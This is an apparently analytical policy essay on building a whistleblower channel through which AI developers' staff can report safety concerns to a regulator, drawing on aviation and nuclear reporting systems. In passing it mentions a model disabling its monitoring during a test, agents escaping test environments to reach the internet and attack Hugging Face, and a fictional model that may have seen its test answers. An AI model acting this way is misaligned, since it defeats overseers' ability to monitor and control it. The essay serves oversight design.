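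The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after a public panel on the NRC's allegation procedures in February 2009. The NRC's policy then was to refer as many allegations as possible to the companies concerned, and POGO wanted it to refer as few as possible. POGO argued that people go to a regulator because they have already tried the company or are afraid to, that managers have a conflict of interest in investigating their own failures, and that a referral can expose the source. It added that companies, unlike the NRC, can't issue subpoenas. POGO had also heard from people who never received a reply, and from others whose new evidence the NRC dismissed because an earlier investigation had found nothing.

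These complaints come from an advocacy group's own contacts, so they don't show how often such failures occurred. The NRC revised its procedure in 2010 after an internal panel reviewed how it handled the allegations about inattentive guards. Its 2024 procedure still tells staff to request information from companies "whenever possible and appropriate" and in every case of urgent danger.

This makes sense because the plant has the records, and its staff can shut down a faulty pump faster than an inspector can reach it. The NRC can also check the company's answer against its own inspections. A regulator without engineers would find that check much harder and might simply pass on the company's denial.

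### Candour and the power to act

| | ASRS | NRC allegation programme |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | NASA, funded by the FAA | The regulator |
| Immunity for the reporter's own mistakes | No fine or suspension for many inadvertent violations | No comparable general waiver |
| Identity | NASA briefly holds the name, then returns it | The NRC usually holds the name and protects it, with exceptions; accepts anonymous reports |
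| Feedback | Returned strip, sometimes a phone call; public newsletter and database | Acknowledgement and a letter with the findings |
| Power to act | Can only alert others | Can inspect, demand records and penalise |
| Recent volume | 106,087 reports in 2023 | 261 allegations in 2024 |

Unlike the SEC, neither system pays people who report. The difference in the number of reports is an imperfect measure of trust, because far more people fly, maintain or direct aircraft than work at nuclear plants, and the two systems invite different kinds of reports. A pilot may send a form after even a minor landing error, but a plant operator will usually tell a supervisor first.

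People are willing to admit mistakes to NASA partly because it has no enforcement power and cannot suspend a pilot's licence. This also means it cannot make an airport repaint a taxiway. Once NASA has returned the strip that identifies the reporter, it cannot ask them whether the repair worked. The system depends on the FAA, airports and airlines to act on its alerts, and on the FAA for its funding.

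The NRC can force a plant to act, but its enforcement powers make it riskier for workers to report problems they helped cause, because they may be giving evidence against themselves. Companies are also entitled to contest penalties, so the NRC has to use evidence in ways that can expose its source.

Candour probably depends on more than NASA's independence. After controllers got their own voluntary programme, their share of ASRS reports rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. ASRS officials thought the reports had become more candid and detailed. NASA had started to receive copies of reports from the new programme, so forwarding may explain some of the rise. Controllers sent only 3% of the reports in February 2026.

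### Evidence that the systems improved safety

The corrected charts at Gipper are good evidence that ASRS removes hazards. The FAA office confirmed that the two charts disagreed and gave a date for correcting them. NASA also says reports contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activity during critical parts of a flight. Those claims are harder to assess because many people worked on such changes, and NASA is describing its own achievements.

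The 2.3 million reports sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) show that people use it, and its alerts show that analysts find information worth passing on. But NASA says the number of accidents it has prevented is "unknowable". Better aircraft, training and air traffic control have also made flying safer since 1976, so a fall in accidents would not show how much ASRS contributed.

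For nuclear power, the NRC can count the allegations that led it to act. Between January 2022 and June 2026, it received 20 allegations from outside sources about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, and it substantiated 11 of them and took regulatory action. For Saint Lucie, it did the same with 9 out of 35. These cases show that people outside the agency gave it information it could use. However, several allegations can concern the same matter, so the counts are not numbers of separate problems, and nobody knows whether inspectors would have found the problems anyway.

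The number of allegations is a poor measure of safety at either kind of workplace. Workers at the two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, made 38 allegations in 2021, during construction, and 4 in 2024. Much of the drop probably came from construction ending.

### How well either model fits AI

ASRS works best when similar events happen in many places. Hundreds of crews may use the same taxiway in a day, so it is hard to tell who reported a confusing sign. A report that a model disabled its monitoring during a particular test may describe a single event seen by four people at one company, and removing their names would not hide who they were. The NRC does not publish allegation figures for most small companies because an employer could more easily identify the source.

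Aviation also has agreed standards for checking reports. The FAA could compare two charts and see that one was wrong. If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards are too weak, experts may disagree about what counts as strong enough, and there may be no agreed standard to check the report against. An AI version of ASRS would need analysts who could judge such claims, and they would send most of their alerts to only a few large developers.

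Some AI failures are more like aviation's. Developers' test environments have similar weaknesses, so a flaw that lets an agent reach the internet at one company may exist at another. If staff could report a near miss to a neutral body, that body could warn other developers before their agents reached the internet too. Nobody gave TWA's pilots such a warning. Developers would have to agree to share this information, and the body would have to remove details that could help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.

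Immunity would transfer less well to AI. The FAA's offer of immunity is valuable to pilots because the agency can take away their licences. AI engineers have no such licence, and the fines in California's and Europe's AI laws fall on developers rather than their employees. An engineer who approved a rushed test is more likely to fear dismissal than a regulator's penalty, and a regulator's promise of immunity would not stop their employer from firing them. Nuclear workers face much the same risk, so the NRC's attention to whether workers at each plant feel free to raise concerns seems more relevant to AI than NASA's neutrality.

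ASRS is also poorly suited to reporting deliberate misconduct. It relies on reports from people who made honest mistakes, and NASA forwards evidence of crimes with names attached. Under the same rules, an engineer who reported that managers had knowingly lied to a regulator could lose their anonymity because they had reported a crime.

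## How could a channel for AI developers' staff work?

In a workable channel, insiders would report directly to a small intake desk at a regulator. The reporting form would ask for facts that officials can check against the developer's own records, and officials would get those records through requests that every developer receives anyway. Parts of this exist already, such as the EU AI Office's two-way inbox, but nobody has tried the whole design.

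### Scope and eligible people

A regulator could accept only reports of broken laws, or reports of serious dangers as well. The narrower scope would mean fewer reports but would exclude warnings about dangerous releases that break no law. It seems better to accept both and label each report by type when it arrives, because officials can fine a company for breaking a law but can often only ask questions about a danger that breaks none.

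California's expert working group seemed at one point to suggest, as a compromise, protecting reports of dangers that break no law only if the company had broken its own policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since a company with a weak policy has few commitments to break.

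The desk should accept reports from anyone who learned of the problem through work. In November 2026 a panel advising California's governor recommended extending protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Ganz and Koch would add outside evaluators, board members and anyone the employer suspects of reporting. Suspects need protection because a developer looking for the source may punish the wrong person. Ganz and Koch also want the law to cover warnings given as part of normal duties. Otherwise a developer could argue that an evaluator who reported a bad result was only doing their job and so was not protected.

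Officials will keep rejecting reports that later prove serious if the channel's scope is too narrow, and will receive many pay disputes and product complaints if it is too wide. Recording the reason for every rejection would reveal either problem.

### The recipient

Outside assessors understand the tests and already work with the developers, so staff might turn to them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that people from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". Assessors from one of these, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who approached them about a hidden result could not count on keeping the conversation secret from the company. OpenAI says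 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

A government recipient needs independence and money as well as technical staff. The US federal centre that tests AI models would be a poor choice now. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. An insider with evidence against a politically favoured company would then have reason to hesitate before going to the centre, though some observers think the arrangement could bring it more funding.

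A neutral body modelled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system would probably hear franker accounts of honest mistakes, but it could not force a developer to hand over its logs. Reports of a hidden test result should go to a regulator, because the power to demand records matters more in those cases. The regulator can preserve some of that frankness by separating the staff who receive reports from the lawyers who bring cases. Only the receiving staff would know who had reported, and they would pass on claims without names. Reports of near misses that other developers could learn from can still go to a neutral body.

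Bullock and Arnold recommend a designated hotline or office partly because they expect there will be no clear chain of command for handling such information without one. An independent auditor could test the chain of command by sending the hotline or office a dummy report and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can interpret a test log.

### Internal reporting first, or direct access

Developers have good reason to want to hear concerns first, because they can fix a fault faster than any official and their staff know the background. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, half of the whistleblowers first reported internally, although at least 83% eventually reported externally.

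OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages internal reports but lets staff go to an outside authority without telling the company, and gives the California Attorney General's hotline as an example. The company runs an anonymous two-way line, aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days, and promises an update within 30. For "AI safety concerns", its compliance team instead checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which the policy says is "not considered a formal investigation". Intentional breaches of safety law or policy count as misconduct, so a report that someone hid a test result could still lead to an investigation, but a report of a weak safeguard might only lead the team to confirm that the responsible managers already know about it.

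In a preliminary assessment, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy still did not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that California law requires, or to a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, though AIWI accepted that OpenAI might provide these in practice.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety commitment. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the executive in charge of that commitment, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* also list an emergency alert system and a general forum for concerns. The criteria in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing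 Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) favour two further safeguards: a channel run by an outside firm and a route to the board that bypasses executives.

The main argument against requiring internal reports is that they let the employer identify whom to punish. AIWI says that 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 involved people who had first reported internally, as did 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. This estimate is rough because the groups differ. Some gap is also inevitable, since an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

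Early notice also gives a dishonest manager time to alter the records. The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that companies that police themselves share only what they want to. It points out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

The regulator should therefore encourage internal reporting but never require it. Companies with trustworthy channels will hear most concerns first anyway. If many insiders tell the desk that they avoided their company's channel, the regulator learns that staff may not trust it.

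### The intake form

The form below turns an opinion into claims that officials can check. The sample answers come from a fictional evaluator who says a developer left a dangerous result out of a filing.

| Question | Sample answer | How officials can use it |
|---|---|---|
| What did you observe yourself, and what did others tell you? | I saw the score. The model completed 7 of 10 simulated attacks on a power grid. A colleague told me a manager had cut it from the filing. | Check the score. Treat the colleague's account as unconfirmed. |
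| When did it happen? | Test on 14 September, filing on 2 October. | Compare the dates with the logs. |
| Which document or log would confirm it, and where is it? Describe it, but do not attach it. | The evaluation database lists the run. The computing cluster keeps separate job records. | Request both kinds of record. |
| How many others could know, and in what roles? | Four evaluators and one manager. | Estimate the risk of exposure and plan interviews. |
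| How confident are you that it happened? | 95% | Compare stated confidence with results over many reports. |
| What do you think it means, and how confident are you? | The model could help real attackers. 60% | Ask an independent expert. |
| What would prove you wrong? | A confidential annex that I haven't seen, or a fault in the test. | Look for these first. |
| Is anything about to happen? | Release in January. | Set a deadline. |
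| Which details could identify you? | Only two of us know that the manager cut it. | Keep this out of all contact with the company. |
| Have you raised it internally? Do you have a dispute or a financial interest? (Optional) | I asked the manager once. I own shares. | Consider possible bias. |

Everything on the form is unverified when it arrives. Once the regulator obtains the records, it can check the date, the score and the location of the log, but it mostly can't check the insider's confidence figures, interpretation of the result or stated motives. Most insiders will report only once, so officials can't learn how much one person exaggerates, but they can learn how often claims made with "95%" confidence turn out to be right across all reports.

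The question about what would prove the report wrong takes an honest person little effort to answer and often saves officials time. A dishonest person can answer it too, and can learn from the form what a convincing report looks like. But if they name a real log, officials will know where to find the evidence against them.

If the questions are too demanding, people will abandon the form halfway. The desk should accept incomplete answers and ask for the rest through the inbox.

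### Secrets and security

Transformer reports that executives fear staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. In a statement that Financial Express reproduced, OpenAI's research leaders defended the October dismissals, saying that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust". An inbox containing reports of failed safety tests would also attract spies and criminals, so developers are right to ask who would guard it.

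To reduce the risk of leaks, people filling in the form describe documents instead of sending them. This also protects insiders, since under OpenAI's policy, taking documents out of its systems is misconduct unless the law protects it. The desk should refuse model weights and working instructions for an attack. Officials could read the most sensitive logs on the developer's premises and take away only notes. If information leaks from the regulator, an outside body should investigate and publish what it finds.

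Bullock and Arnold argue that a secure office benefits companies as well as insiders, because it lowers the chance that secrets reach competitors. This argument depends on the office being more secure than the alternatives, and the regulator would have to prove that it is.

### Protection, mistakes and money

Insiders should be able to start anonymously and give their names later. A source who gives their name in confidence is easier to question and to protect in court than an anonymous one, but many people will not give a name until they know whether the regulator will take them seriously. Of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two later lost it.

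Anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove, because an employer can say that it did not know about the report. The inbox could issue a dated receipt with a secret code. If the company dismissed the evaluator a month later, the evaluator could use the code to prove that the report came first, but not that the company knew about it.

The law should protect honest mistakes. Ganz and Koch would protect a report if a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed it, whatever the reporter's motive. OpenAI's policy uses a similar test and denies protection only to people who knowingly make false or misleading reports. Developers can fairly object that answering mistaken reports burdens them. Limiting the first check to a small step, such as one request for records, would remove much of that burden.

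Protection also has to come quickly. Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to keep people in their jobs while a case continues. They propose that foreign staff who lose their visas get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable until the complaint ends. They also want compensation to explicitly include equity. Median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, so back pay based on salary alone would replace only about half of an engineer's pay.

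Beri and Baker favour rewards, but a new channel with few investigators might do better to start with a fund that replaces lost pay and equity, because this should attract fewer speculative claims. A European regulator could reasonably choose rewards, because its fines are large enough to pay for them.

If protection is failing, people will leave their employers soon after reporting and almost nobody will give their name. The desk should ask every reporter it can reach what has happened to them, three months after the report and again after a year.

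### Triage

Suppose the desk receives 200 reports in a year and 10% concern a real problem. A first screen passes 90% of the real reports and 20% of the unfounded ones. The regulator then investigates 54 reports, 18 real and 36 unfounded, and has wrongly rejected two real ones. One in three investigations would concern a real problem, compared with one in ten if officials had picked reports at random.

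If an investigator can complete nine cases a year, the regulator needs six investigators for the 54 cases, plus about one more person to screen reports at a day each. If it has only three investigators and they choose cases at random, it finds nine of the real ones. The table shows what happens when the screen, the evidence or the number of reports changes. The table assumes that every full investigation finds the truth.

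| Situation | Real cases passed | Unfounded cases passed | Investigations needed | Real cases found by six investigators | Real cases found by three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 reports, 20 real | 18 | 36 | 54 | 18 | 9 |
| Stricter screen, which passes 60% of real and 8% of unfounded reports | 12 | 14 | 26 | 12 | 12 |
| Better evidence, so that the screen passes 90% and 5% | 18 | 9 | 27 | 18 | 18 |
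| 400 reports, 30 real, with the original screen | 27 | 74 | 101 | 14 | 7 |
| 400 reports, 30 real, with better evidence | 27 | 19 | 46 | 27 | 16 |

In this example, better evidence helps as much as three extra investigators. A stricter screen helps a small team, but it discards eight of the 20 real cases. If nothing else changes, publicity makes the results worse, even though it brings in more reports, including more real ones. A regulator should therefore improve its form and hire staff before it advertises the channel.

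Officials should also rank cases by potential harm. A 10% chance that a model can attack a power grid deserves attention before a 60% chance that a company filed a form late.

Mistakes in screening are hard to notice. The screen in the first row rejects 146 reports, of which two are real. If a supervisor rechecks ten of them at random, the chance of finding at least one of the real reports is 13%, so finding none is weak evidence that the screening worked. The desk should keep rejected reports on file and search them after every serious incident.

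### Checking one report

Suppose the evaluator submits the sample form on 20 October. The desk replies the next day and asks whether the evaluation database keeps deleted runs. It then separates the checkable claim that a result is missing from the filing from the judgement that the model is dangerous. The checkable claim passes the screen.

Under a standing rule, the regulator uses its legal power to demand records thirty days after every filing. The developer must then hand over a list of every test it ran on the model in the previous six months, with the dates, the full results and a reason for each result it left out of the filing. This developer filed on 2 October, so the request goes out on 1 November whether or not anyone has reported, and the company can't tell from it that someone did. Officials read the September test first, but the company can't see which entries they read. A routine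 request conceals the report better than a random inspection would, but it works only for the records it covers.

There are three likely results:

- The list includes the test, with a score of 7 out of 10. Officials can now ask why the filing omits it, and can cite the company's own list as the reason for asking. The company replies that the test was faulty because the model had access to the answers. An independent expert reads the log to see whether that is true. The evaluator was right about the omission and may still be wrong about the danger.
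- The list doesn't include the test. The regulator asks for the computing cluster's job records for all evaluations in the period. If they show a run on 14 September that is missing from the list, the company has given the regulator an incomplete list as well as an incomplete filing. If they show nothing, officials go back to the evaluator with questions.
- The list includes the test with a harmless score, and the log supports it. The desk tells the evaluator, allows time for a reply, and closes the file with a note that officials investigated the claim and found it wrong.

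Officials should leave out the colleague's story about the manager, which only two people know, unless an email or another record gives them an independent reason to ask about it.

A regulator that has no routine request to use could send the same request to every large developer in the same week. This would partly disguise an insider's tip, but it takes more work, and a company with something to hide would still wonder about the timing.

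### If release is days away

Now suppose the company plans to release the model on 24 October, four days after the report and eight days before the routine request. Waiting for the routine request protects the evaluator but may leave the public exposed to the reported risk.

It would help most if the regulator required a senior executive to sign a statement before every release that the filing includes every result from tests of dangerous capabilities. The executive would have to sign whether or not any staff had reported a concern to the regulator. An executive who knew that a result had been left out would then have to correct the filing or sign a false statement. This would not help if nobody had told the executive about the missing result.

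Without that step, officials can demand the test list within 24 hours and accept that the company may guess why they asked. The desk should first warn the evaluator and ask for consent, but it should not require consent when many lives could be at stake.

How far the regulator should go depends on whether the company can undo the release and on how strong the evidence is. The company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a few days' delay in checking may be tolerable, but it can't recall weights that anyone can download. In the triage example, two out of three reports that pass the screen are unfounded, which is acceptable for asking an urgent question but probably not for blocking a release.

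The regulator may also lack the power to block one. The California panel recommended letting officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, but this is only a proposal. Wiblin, a critic of a leaked federal bill that Anthropic circulated, writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the bill would make such orders harder to obtain. By his account, the Commerce Secretary would have to prove to a single court that a risk was imminent, and an order would expire after 45 days. An anonymous report could hardly meet that standard by itself, but officials could learn from it which log to put before the judge.

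### Action, feedback and publication

If the regulator confirms the omission, it can order a correction, require a new test or impose a fine. Its response should match what it has proved, so a missing result justifies ordering a corrected filing even if experts still disagree about the danger. If officials keep confirming problems but companies change nothing, the channel has failed at this step.

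Ganz and Koch think people are deterred from reporting mainly by the belief that nobody will act, so they recommend fixed deadlines for replies, like those of the EU AI Office. The desk should tell the insider which kinds of record officials examined and what they concluded, and let the insider point out anything the officials missed. It can't pass on the company's confidential explanation, so some insiders will remain dissatisfied. If insiders repeatedly write to ask "did you read this?", the feedback is inadequate.

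The regulator should publish how many reports it received, investigated and confirmed, and how long each stage took. Separate figures for each company would be more informative, but an entry such as "one report, confirmed" could expose the person who made the report. Combining the companies' figures and waiting a year to publish them reduces that risk.

### Signs of a dead channel

A quiet inbox may mean that developers are behaving well or that nobody trusts the desk. Four measures together can help to distinguish these.

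| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | Half of reporters wait more than a week | Automatic replies look fast, so the regulator should count only replies from a person |
| Share of reports confirmed | It falls while officials investigate fewer reports | It also falls when good conduct leaves less to find |
| Staff awareness and trust | Few staff can name the channel or would use it | Staff may give safe answers if the employer runs the survey |
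| Problems found later that nobody reported | Staff had known about most of them | Problems can take years to come to light |

Low awareness is likely to be a problem. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their own companies' policies, and they may know even less about a distant regulator's channel. Beri and Baker note that the SEC's programme started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of it, and suggest mandatory training. A low number of reports in the first year would therefore not prove that the channel is badly designed.

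Unreported problems are the best evidence of how well the channel works, because they show what it missed. Suppose ten serious problems come to light over two years through accidents, inspections and reports. Staff knew about eight of them in advance but reported only two through the channel, a quarter of what they could have reported. Investigators should ask the people who knew about the other six whether they had heard of the channel, whether they thought it covered their concern, and what stopped them from using it.

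### A pilot of two designs

A pilot could compare a regulator's desk with a neutral intake office, since it is hard to settle by argument which is better. Both designs would use the same form. In one, the regulator's desk would receive reports and question insiders. In the other, an independent office would do both, then remove identifying details and send the regulator a summary.

The organisers could test accuracy with mock filings, because nobody knows in advance whether a real report is correct. They would create 120 filings at developers that agree to take part, and omit a bad result from half of them. For each filing, one volunteer from a group of five colleagues would send a report. If the filing was complete, the organisers would give the volunteer a misleading clue, such as an early score that the team later corrected. The organisers would randomly assign 60 cases to each of the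 two designs, including 30 with an omission.

The organisers would count how many omissions officials found, how many complete filings they wrongly challenged and how many hours they spent. The company's security staff would also try to identify the volunteer in each group. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time, so a much higher success rate would show that the design exposes its sources.

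This test would probably detect a large difference, such as one design finding 90% of omissions and the other 60%, but it could not reliably distinguish 90% from 80%. Comparing real reports would take far longer. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of reports confirmed, the regulator would need about 680 reports under each design, which would take nearly seven years at 200 reports a year across both designs.

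A drill can't show who would dare to report, because its volunteers have nothing to fear. An independent body could survey staff at several developers, show each person one of the two designs at random, and ask whether they would use it for a problem like the missing result. People may overstate their willingness to report, but the difference between the two groups would still be informative. The organisers should also publish their decision rule in advance. They might adopt the neutral office only if officials found at least 90% as many omissions through it as through the regulator's own desk, and it either made sources clearly harder to identify or made staff clearly more willing to report.
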